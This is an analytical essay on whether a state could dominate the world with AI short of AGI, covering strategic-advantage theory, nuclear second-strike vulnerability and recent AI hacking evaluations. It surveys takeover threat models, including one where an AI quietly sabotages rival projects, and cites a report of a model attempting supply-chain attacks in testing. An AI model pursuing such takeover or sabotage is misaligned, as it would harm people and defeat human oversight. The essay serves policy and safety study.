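# How one actor could gain control of the world through AI short of AGI, and what could persuade states to prevent it

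## What would it mean for one actor to gain control without AGI?

A state, or a group within one, might use artificial intelligence (AI) to gain power over every other state. Most writers on this possibility assume it would take artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Fewer consider whether a more limited system could be enough. A sub-AGI system might be extraordinary at breaking into computer networks or tracking submarines but unremarkable at most other work. It would give its holder a narrow advantage, meaning a large lead in one or a few domains without general superiority.

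Three features define the scenario. First, humans choose the AI system's targets and decide when to use it, as they would with any weapon or intelligence service. Second, the system is not general. Third, the system's holder can overrule every other state, including its strongest rivals, on the matters the holder cares about.

It would be very hard for one actor to overrule every other state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gave an early account of the world order that could result. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Either a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify. Bostrom thought that a singleton might form if one state, elite group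 or individual gained a decisive technological lead and used it to stop others from catching up. He had in mind superintelligence and advanced molecular nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules). Later writers argued that less general AI could also provide such a lead.

### Degrees of advantage

Most of this literature uses a term from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), decisive strategic advantage, which means a superiority, technological or otherwise, great enough for "complete world domination". Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, set a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. By this Sotala means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. A state with a major strategic advantage could devastate its rivals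 and still be unable to govern them. Domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. The standard also changes over time, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today.

Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes a more practical test for domination. An actor has a decisive advantage if it can unilaterally stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to advance, and could plausibly muster the political will to do so. Bostrom treated ability and willingness separately, but Pimpale combines them because an option that an actor would never take gives it little power. For example, a terrorist group might use a weapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity, but a democratic government could not. This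 definition seems better for scenarios in which humans hold the advantage, since governments face political limits that the imagined superintelligence does not.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how AI might reorder relations between states, describes three stable outcomes. The outcome is unipolar if one nation gains a decisive advantage and uses it to control the future, and multipolar if several powers remain able to resist one another. The third outcome is existential catastrophe.

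Writers on the subject usually tie these outcomes to takeoff, the period in which AI passes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Pimpale puts a fast takeoff at hours to weeks and a slow one at months to years. On this view, decisive advantages are less likely in a slow takeoff because several projects would be improving at once and none would have a massive lead. A narrow advantage depends instead on a gap between one actor and the rest in a domain that matters, which could come from data, money, secrecy or a single discovery.

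### Neighbouring scenarios

This scenario differs from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Most of the arguments about narrow capability were first made about loss of control, with the AI itself as the would-be ruler. They change when a government takes the AI's place, a case the original sources mostly do not consider. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, observes that nations avoid using engineered pandemics partly because the disease could spread back to them, whereas an AI with no biological parts might not have that worry. A government would, so capabilities that strike selectively should matter more to it than plagues. Sotala also notes that an AI that destroyed civilisation would need some way to run power plants and rebuild afterwards. A major state already has power plants,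 an army, a tax base and perhaps nuclear weapons, so its AI would have much less to supply.

Competitors in a race to AGI want the general system because they expect it to give them superiority. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that rivalry between the leading AI powers, especially the United States and China, will intensify as the ability to build AGI gets closer. In the sub-AGI scenario, one actor gains superiority earlier, possibly through a programme that nobody had described as an attempt to build AGI.

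Plotters could also use AI to seize the government of their own country. They would have to defeat its institutions, but foreign armies would remain intact. Such a coup could still be the first stage of a wider bid for control. Pimpale asks how long someone would need to control a superintelligence to dominate the world with it, and offers two test cases: a rogue employee with access for a few hours, and a military junta that holds it for a few days.

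### How the idea developed

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines design better machines until humans are far behind. This loop was long the usual reason for thinking that one system could overpower the world. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that serious danger does not depend on it.

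Sotala argued in a 2016 essay that an AI's level in some offensive capability has to exceed humanity's level in the matching defence, but that the AI does not need to surpass humanity at everything. Sotala's example is an AI that outclasses the world's biological defences and has moderate skill in logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses legally purchased drone factories to build its own infrastructure. A fairly small edge in one crucial skill might be enough, because defenders must succeed every time and an attacker only once. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that attack is easier than defence. Sotala supports the assumption with remarks by the security writer Bruce Schneier, who also said that society has mostly won so far because attackers could not do enough damage to destroy it.

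*Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (Alex Mennen, 2017) argues that AI systems could take over the world without an intelligence explosion happening first, if they become better at taking over the world than at programming AI. Mennen saw no strong reason to be confident that the explosion would come first, since tasks vary greatly in how hard they are for machines relative to people, and machines were then bad at programming AI. A system well above human level in a few domains might find a weakness that no human would think of, or might excel at some other branch of engineering. But Mennen also concluded that such a system would exceed humans by a smaller margin than one produced by an intelligence explosion, so its bid for power would be more likely to fail and containment more likely to work.

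Part of that argument, that AI research would resist automation, is harder to believe now than when machines could hardly program. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims software engineering as a particular strength of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. The possibility still stands, because Mennen's claim was about relative difficulty and writing software is not the same as inventing better AI.

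In 2018 Sotala called the narrower skills "crucial capabilities" and concentrated on three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. According to the publisher's summary of the chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, they could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence. One of Sotala's illustrations comes close to the human-directed case. Google follows the advice of a strategic AI, grows too powerful for society to restrain, and quietly sabotages competing AI projects until it is the dominant power in the world. Sotala still classes the AI, rather than the people following its advice, as "effectively in control".

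In a 2018 paper, Alexey Turchin, a writer on global catastrophic risks, argued that a nuclear superpower could use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage and then set up a worldwide "AI police" to prevent the building of superintelligence. The paper sorts the systems that might provide such an advantage into four broad kinds.

| Kind of system | Where its power comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
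| Data-driven systems | Very large stores of data, which make up for limited reasoning | Mass surveillance joined to pattern-finding; simulations of the world and its people |
| Limited problem solvers | Better-than-human performance within one field | Code-breaking; control of drone swarms; strategic game-playing; weapons engineering |
| Aids to group intelligence | Better collective thinking by the people who use them | Shared knowledge platforms; assistants that log discussions and supply relevant links; pooled forecasts |
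| Systems for informational dominance | Knowledge of everything that a rival does | Spyware in all computers; code-breaking with quantum computers |

Turchin lists several separate uses of AI. A state might work out how to win a nuclear war with little damage to itself, then use the threat of one to force surrender. It might design new biological weapons or nanotechnology. Or it might plant hidden switches in an enemy's infrastructure and cut its military communications. Turchin also lists drone swarms, financial instruments and mass persuasion.

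Turchin lists possibilities that range from existing police software to spying robots the size of a grain of salt, and attaches no costs or probabilities to most of them. One of the most powerful is a model of the world so complete that a state could play it like a board game, but he considers this unlikely without AGI. He also concedes that most of the possibilities would give only a major strategic advantage, and that a decisive one would probably require several systems together. He thinks that the smaller the advantage, the riskier and more violent the attempt to use it would be.

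A later comparison of takeover scenarios on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, includes a variant that requires even less. The winning system is not much more capable than its rivals but has "a single good trick", which could be exceptional manipulation, a specific deadly technology, or skill in cyberattack. This variant doesn't need an enormous, concentrated research effort, but it assumes that human society has some unique weakness that a narrow system can find and exploit. One commenter sees the difference as a matter of degree, with somewhat less research and somewhat more vulnerability, and suspects that there are hard limits to how good some of these tricks, including persuasion, can get. Nobody in this literature has shown that a large enough weakness exists.

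### Three conditions for success

Together, these arguments imply that an actor with a narrow advantage gains control only if its capability beats every rival's defences, it acts before they catch up, and it knows it can win.

The condition about defences comes from Sotala, who adds that no fixed level of skill is dangerous in itself. For example, how good an attacker must be at biological warfare depends on how good the world is at stopping disease. Pimpale gives several reasons why technical brilliance may not lead to military superiority. A new weapon may need large amounts of power and slow physical experiments. Armed forces may struggle to integrate it, and it may malfunction when they first use it in the field. The victim of a devastating attack may still be able to launch a few nuclear weapons in reply. The word "all" makes the condition harder to meet, because a state that disarmed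 its main rival would still face every other nuclear power.

For the timing, two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, offer a simple model. They built it for contests between two AGIs, and using it for states is an inference. The model has three quantities that matter: attack time (AT), which the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack; lag time (LT), by which the follower trails; and defence time (DT), which the follower needs to build a defence. Both sides also spend the same time in takeoff (TT). The leader can strike at TT + AT, and the follower is safe at LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and drops out, so the leader wins if

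AT < LT + DT.

For a state, the closest counterpart to attack time is conversion time, the time it needs to turn a technical lead into control over others. Suppose a government needs eighteen months for this, while its rival trails by twelve months and needs three more to prepare a defence. The attempt fails because the rival is ready after fifteen months. If the government can cut its conversion time to twelve months, it succeeds. A head start can therefore let the leader succeed even when attack is slower than defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an illustrative example in which the lag probably runs to months, attack and defence each take days, and the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92 per cent. Days would be very fast, however, for any plan that involved building weapons or moving troops.

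The model also simplifies what states do by assuming that its two parties cannot bargain, that they know who is ahead, and that any completed defence stops an attack entirely. A nuclear-armed rival has, in effect, completed its defence before the contest starts. A long lead over such a rival gains nothing unless the new capability can neutralise the arsenal, so the condition about defences is the harder one to meet. History also gives some reason to doubt long leads. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* defends the possibility of such an advantage, but grants that throughout the Industrial Revolution at least a few nations were at the leading edge and kept each other in check.

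Turchin points out that a state could hold a winning advantage without realising it, because rivals keep their own capabilities vague. In 1947, when only the United States had atomic weapons, the Soviet Union hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret. Both sides may hold back if neither can tell who would win, but if one overestimates itself, the result may be a world war. Turchin therefore proposes seeking superiority in intelligence-gathering first, since a state that can read its rivals' secrets can also measure their strength. He cites the British machines that broke the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Their makers could infer that they were ahead, because an enemy with similar machines would have switched to harder codes.

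Gaining control is harder with capabilities that must stay secret. Pimpale separates public capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which remain effective after their owner reveals them, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew about them. A state can demonstrate a public capability and then rely on threats, but it cannot fully rehearse a covert one against the systems it means to defeat, so it would have to act on an estimate of whether it would work. Pimpale expects covert capabilities to cause more harm because their holders have to use them to get any benefit.

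### Where AGI begins

All of this assumes that one can tell a sub-AGI system from AGI. In 2015 Krakovna described existing AI as narrow, meaning good at particular tasks such as chess or *Jeopardy!*. The leading models of 2026 do not fit that description. They write software, do mathematics, operate computers and draft legal documents, though they are much better at some of these tasks than at others.

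OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the message "Welcome to the AGI era" (Ina Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI did not formally repeat the claim in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times).

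Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived, without defining it or giving further evidence. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) contrasts his claim with objections from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field. Marcus replied that such announcements confuse the debate, and that Astra does not meet conventional definitions of AGI because strong results in areas such as programming do not establish general ability.

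The dispute over AGI is partly about its definition. OpenAI's Charter defines it as largely autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A definition based on nearly all cognitive tasks requires more breadth. The test results do not settle the matter under either definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions, when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, which remove that memory. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said that even the higher score does not prove AGI, because the puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound.

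The unevenness is clearer across different kinds of work. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step office workflows. OpenAI says it can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. Such a model could help an actor gain a narrow advantage in hacking, whether or not one calls it AGI. But these scores come from fixed tests, and a strategic advantage depends on how far the model is ahead of a rival's systems and defences, which no public benchmark measures.

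## Could AI leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate?

A state has a second-strike capability if it can still destroy its rival's cities after suffering a nuclear attack. Such a state is very hard to coerce. This capability is the main obstacle to turning a narrow advantage in AI into control of the world, because even a state with better hackers, drones or factories cannot safely threaten anything that its nuclear-armed rivals would risk a war to keep.

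The political scientist James Fearon explains the barrier in a chapter of the RAND collection, using North Korea as his example. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's arsenal now protects it from invasion, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, has failed to make it give up its weapons programme. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, attributes this to a nuclear state's ability to devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill, and conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side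 may win if it cares more about the outcome. Fearon deliberately uses "AGI" to cover everything from present machine learning to superintelligence, so his argument also applies to systems short of AGI.

Nuclear states protect their forces by hiding them, moving them and keeping several kinds. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) describes two ways of protecting submarines. American submarines patrol alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, so they stay near home in "bastions" guarded by aircraft, surface ships, attack submarines and shore-based air defences. States also disperse their command networks, which carry warnings to leaders and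 orders to the forces. The American network has more than 150 separate systems.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might defeat these protections. An attacker could destroy its victim's whole arsenal, cut the command networks, or build defences that stop any missiles the victim launches. It would probably need to combine these methods.

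### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The worry that better sensors will expose hidden weapons is older than the current AI race. Gottemoeller (2021), a former American arms negotiator, argued that sensors everywhere and analysis of very large data sets could together reveal even moving targets such as submarines and mobile missiles. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, agreed that such technologies could weaken deterrence, but added that they might also help states deceive their enemies and communicate with their own forces.

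AI would contribute mainly by picking faint signals out of noisy data. To find submarines, software could combine sonar recordings, readings from magnetic detectors that respond to steel hulls, and satellite radar images that might show a wake on the surface. All this data has to come from physical equipment. Asia Times describes fleets of cheap uncrewed vessels carrying sonar and radar, and a technique that could turn ordinary undersea internet cables into vibration sensors. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes large constellations of radar and laser satellites. He adds that only underwater drones could track submarines consistently, since satellites would reveal their positions only briefly.

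The attacker would then have to sink every submarine at nearly the same moment. Stefanick considers American attack submarines the most potent threat to Russian and Chinese missile submarines. But the number of American attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022, and better software does not fix that shortage.

In the latest study of the subject, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the most commonly mentioned technologies and found that AI can improve submarine detection only by processing signals from passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound. He calls the gains evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In an earlier seminar, he concluded that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what currently limits detection, and that satellites and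 lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future.

Pimpale and Sanchez therefore disagree about satellites. Pimpale thinks disarming strikes have been too expensive, and that AI will lower the cost. If Sanchez is right, a state could buy thousands of cheap satellites and still not find the submarines. Sanchez has the stronger case, since he made rough calculations for each kind of sensor, and Pimpale concedes that the lasers would need clear weather. But Sanchez judged the AI methods from unclassified research, and navies do not publish their best results.

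States can also protect their submarines in many ways, such as by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Stefanick adds that any detection system must trade missed submarines against false alarms. He also says new sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in a distant ocean, so Russia and China could use them to guard their bastions before the United States could use them to search there. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Fearon reports a colleague's more unusual suggestion of putting the submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow.

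This protection has had gaps before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But according to Winter-Levy, the tracking was never good enough for the United States to disarm the Soviet Union.

Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. States already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can read. They also have plenty of pictures of the launch trucks, some of which China parades through Beijing. AI could learn from these to recognise the trucks and greatly reduce the area an attacker must search. In most unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker then bombards the remaining area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area takes fewer warheads. The defender can cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks, drive faster or,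 in a crisis, attack the satellites. It can also move the trucks at night or under cloud, though that helps less against radar satellites, which work in the dark and in any weather. Most of these measures are cheap and do not require the defender to have equally good AI.

### Disrupting command systems

An attacker that could not find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire them. AI could search for flaws in the software that warns of attacks and transmits orders. It could also help track mobile and airborne command posts, or improve weapons against early-warning satellites. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess.

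Jim Mitre of RAND described a related danger to the US Senate in March 2025. The first problem in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) is "wonder weapons", the possibility that AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive capability that its rivals lack. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim completely unable to strike back in cyberspace. The victim would still have its nuclear weapons, though. To control a nuclear power, the attacker would also have to get into the separate and much better protected systems that order a launch.

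Even if such an attack succeeded, Fearon expects the damage to command networks to be temporary, so the attacker would then have to attack physically or overthrow the government. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI helps little against them, because they are hard to destroy rather than hard to find.

Defenders can disconnect (or "air-gap") the most important systems from outside networks and run backups on different software and frequencies. Fearon suggests protecting messages that must travel by radio with both encryption and random code tables on paper. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their whole government. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During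 the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if the country lost its leadership.

Recent progress in hacking has made these protections more important. Pimpale cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at discovering software vulnerabilities, as evidence that an attacker could confuse or delay a warning system, or make its operators trust it less. But he thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack such a system outright. An attacker would also have great trouble rehearsing. Testing malicious software on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the network's design, which is closely guarded. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that the United States' modernisation of its nuclear command needs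 better governance and resilience as well as technical upgrades.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

With good enough missile defence, an attacker could fail to destroy some of its enemy's weapons and still intercept them after launch. AI could predict a missile's path, speed up decisions after a launch, and help tell warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter interceptors. The attacker would still need to build enough interceptors, radars and satellites to stop a large attack from any direction in under half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might block North Korea's long-range missiles but would certainly not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's.

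Pimpale makes the most detailed argument that AI could change this. It depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses financially however well the interceptors work. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would win the spending contest and could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

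That example assumes that interceptors become a hundred times cheaper, whereas Pimpale forecasts that the cost of military hardware will fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor level with the missile at $1 million each, and decoys would still be much cheaper than either. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. The two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, their costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the fall would have to come from manufacturing and materials. Pimpale argues that some of those costs would fall too, because components such as satellite star trackers sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

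The other side can also get past the interceptors by launching many missiles at once, adding decoys, or using hypersonic missiles that change course in flight. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of miles, apparently in part because the United States built missile defences and withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Fearon adds that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance. A missile shield also takes years to build, and rivals would see it being built and use that time to prepare countermeasures.

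### Planning a strike that leaves nothing

A disarming strike would have to succeed within minutes. The attacker would need accurate missiles for the silos, up-to-date positions for every mobile target, and some means of preventing the victim from launching as soon as it detected the attack. AI could help assign targets, coordinate thousands of steps and simulate the result.

Suppose a state has 300 nuclear weapons and a strike destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average 300 × (1 − *p*) weapons survive. The chance that none survives is *p*³⁰⁰, which is small unless *p* is very close to 1.

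| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 3 | about 5% |
| 0.999 | 0.3 | about 74% |
| 0.99983 | 0.05 | about 95% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon would therefore miss at least one 19 times out of 20. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need to be about 99.98 per cent reliable against each weapon, or fail roughly once in 5,800 attempts. Missile defence could make up some of the difference. If the strike were 99 per cent reliable and interceptors stopped about 98 per cent of the surviving weapons, the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance that none got through.

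These results assume that each weapon survives or fails independently, which would not hold if a single failure in command could disable them all. Suppose all 300 weapons need an order sent through one network, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of silencing it but no other way to stop them. The average number of usable weapons is still three, but either all 300 can fire or none can, so the chance of no retaliation rises from 5 per cent to 99 per cent. This is why command systems are such tempting targets, and why states give submarine commanders a way to act without orders. Weapons on the same submarine are not independent either, because sinking it destroys every warhead on board, which may be as many as 200.

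A single failure can also ruin the attacker's plan by affecting many strikes at once. News of the attack might leak before it began, or recognition software might mistake decoys for launchers across a whole country. If the chance of such a failure is 10 per cent, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however reliable each shot is. An attacker that relied on one AI system for most of its targeting would be especially vulnerable to such failures.

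### Would a leader trust the estimate?

Nobody could check these probabilities by experiment. Fearon points out that a disarming strike happens only once and depends on thousands of uncertain steps, so even a very capable AI would have no real results to test its forecast against. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work he cites, argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy is less sure of that, but thinks the lack of testing affects every part of the plan. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, since acting on that claim would put the president's own cities at risk if it were wrong.

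How certain of success a leader would need to be before striking depends on politics as well as technology. Many academic strategists hold that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal is almost useless, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the attacker. The US government has long favoured "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so weapons that reduce the damage are worth having. A government with this view might settle for much less than a perfect strike, particularly if it already expected a nuclear war.

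Moral limits might weaken too. In the Cold War, planners expected even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions through radioactive fallout. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles with much smaller warheads could reduce the deaths to tens of thousands, which he considers within the range of wars states are willing to start. His estimate assumes nothing survives to retaliate. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons, and Winter-Levy attributes this partly to fear of public disapproval and of becoming the aggressor in a new war.

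Most specialists in this debate expect deterrence to survive. Fearon considers Mitre's wonder weapons too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) finds it "almost impossible" to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. Weisiger adds that even a state with a nuclear monopoly might struggle to turn it into political control, since nuclear powers have often done badly in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Weisiger wrote the paper for Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that commissioned the RAND papers jointly with RAND.

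By contrast, Pimpale expects a large AI lead to make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons will protect states only temporarily, and that those without a comparable AI base will not improve their forces fast enough. Both arguments depend on the leader acting before its rivals can adapt, and Winter-Levy agrees that whether it can do so is the critical question.

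Those arguments are weaker for AI short of AGI. The fall in costs that Pimpale describes would require AI to automate most of the work of electrical, mechanical and computer engineers, and perhaps some research in physics. A system that broad would be close to AGI. A narrow system might still give a state an advantage by analysing data that the state already collects. Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not know this had happened, whereas they would notice a fleet of new satellites or interceptors. But this hidden advantage would help most against mobile launchers. The state would still have to find its rival's submarines, which seems to require equipment that it could not easily hide.

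To control the world, a state would have to be able to disable every other nuclear arsenal at once, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Pimpale argues that it could then get its way by threats alone. But if it proved the threat by showing its rivals how it had found their weapons, they could move the weapons.

### The danger of a mistaken fear

A state that feared being disarmed might start a war even if no rival could actually disarm it. Karl Mueller, also writing in the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can do. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". Fearon doubts that a leader would launch a planned strike simply because the odds had improved. He worries more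 about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will attack first.

Weisiger expects military AI to be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore advise governments to be careful about saying they must race to build a wonder weapon. Such a statement could alarm a rival even if the weapon never worked.

Fear could also change how states use AI. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are more likely to adopt AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed if they lack confidence in their second-strike capability. If AI makes a government doubt its deterrent, the government may therefore hand more of its warning and response to AI. NTI (2025), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, warns that keeping a human in charge of nuclear decisions may not be enough, because AI and other new technologies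 can make the information that the human relies on less trustworthy.

Many precautions that protect a deterrent also make accidents more likely. A worried state might build more warheads, drive its mobile launchers faster or give junior commanders the authority to fire. It might also plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, or try to sabotage its rival's AI programme before the lead grew too large. Each of these steps would alarm the rival further.

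Ordinary military operations could raise the same fears. In a conventional war, the US Navy might hunt Chinese attack submarines in the waters where China keeps its missile submarines. Stefanick notes that this could threaten the missile submarines even if the United States did not intend to disarm China. Chinese leaders who already believed that AI had made their submarines easier to find would be more likely to mistake the hunt for the start of a first strike.

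## Could superiority in hacking, intelligence or persuasion be enough?

A state that could not destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons might try to gain power over them through information. It could break into the computers they depend on, read their secrets, or change what their people and leaders believe. None of this requires fleets of satellites or interceptors, and much of it could stay hidden. There is far more public evidence about AI's ability to hack than about its use for intelligence or persuasion, because governments and AI companies now regularly test models for hacking.

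### What the hacking tests found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* reports that Anthropic gave only a select group of organisations access to it. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, the accompanying Project Glasswing was meant to give some of the world's largest technology companies a head start on fixing the flaws Mythos could find.

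Governments reacted quickly. In an open letter on 15 April, the British minister Liz Kendall warned business leaders that AI could now do hacking work that used to take rare expertise. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called models like Mythos "warning shots". But he did not yet consider AI a threat to national security, because he thought the models were exposing more weaknesses without finding new kinds of attack. Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, an American foreign-policy institute, wrote that at that month's meetings in Washington, central bankers and finance leaders raised Mythos in private as often as slow growth or energy prices. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments also wanted the model's abilities independently verified.

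The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take humans 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

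A newer version of Mythos finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, Cooling Tower, whose network includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and the models released that spring exceeded that trend.

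OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so a second company had matched Mythos's first result within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a lead in hacking alone will be hard to keep, because a rival could acquire the same skill by building a better general model.

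In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased GPT-6 Astra. By the launch in September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold because it could attack many well-protected systems largely by itself.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence of its hacking ability than it looks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the benchmark supplies known flaws along with their patches and debugging tools, and combines the results of five attempts at each. OpenAI also warned that the model might have seen some of these flaws before. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides a more useful comparison. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, gave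 models 226 challenges on real systems. Astra solved 86, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

The strongest result so far came on 1 December 2026. The AI Security Institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much better security and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

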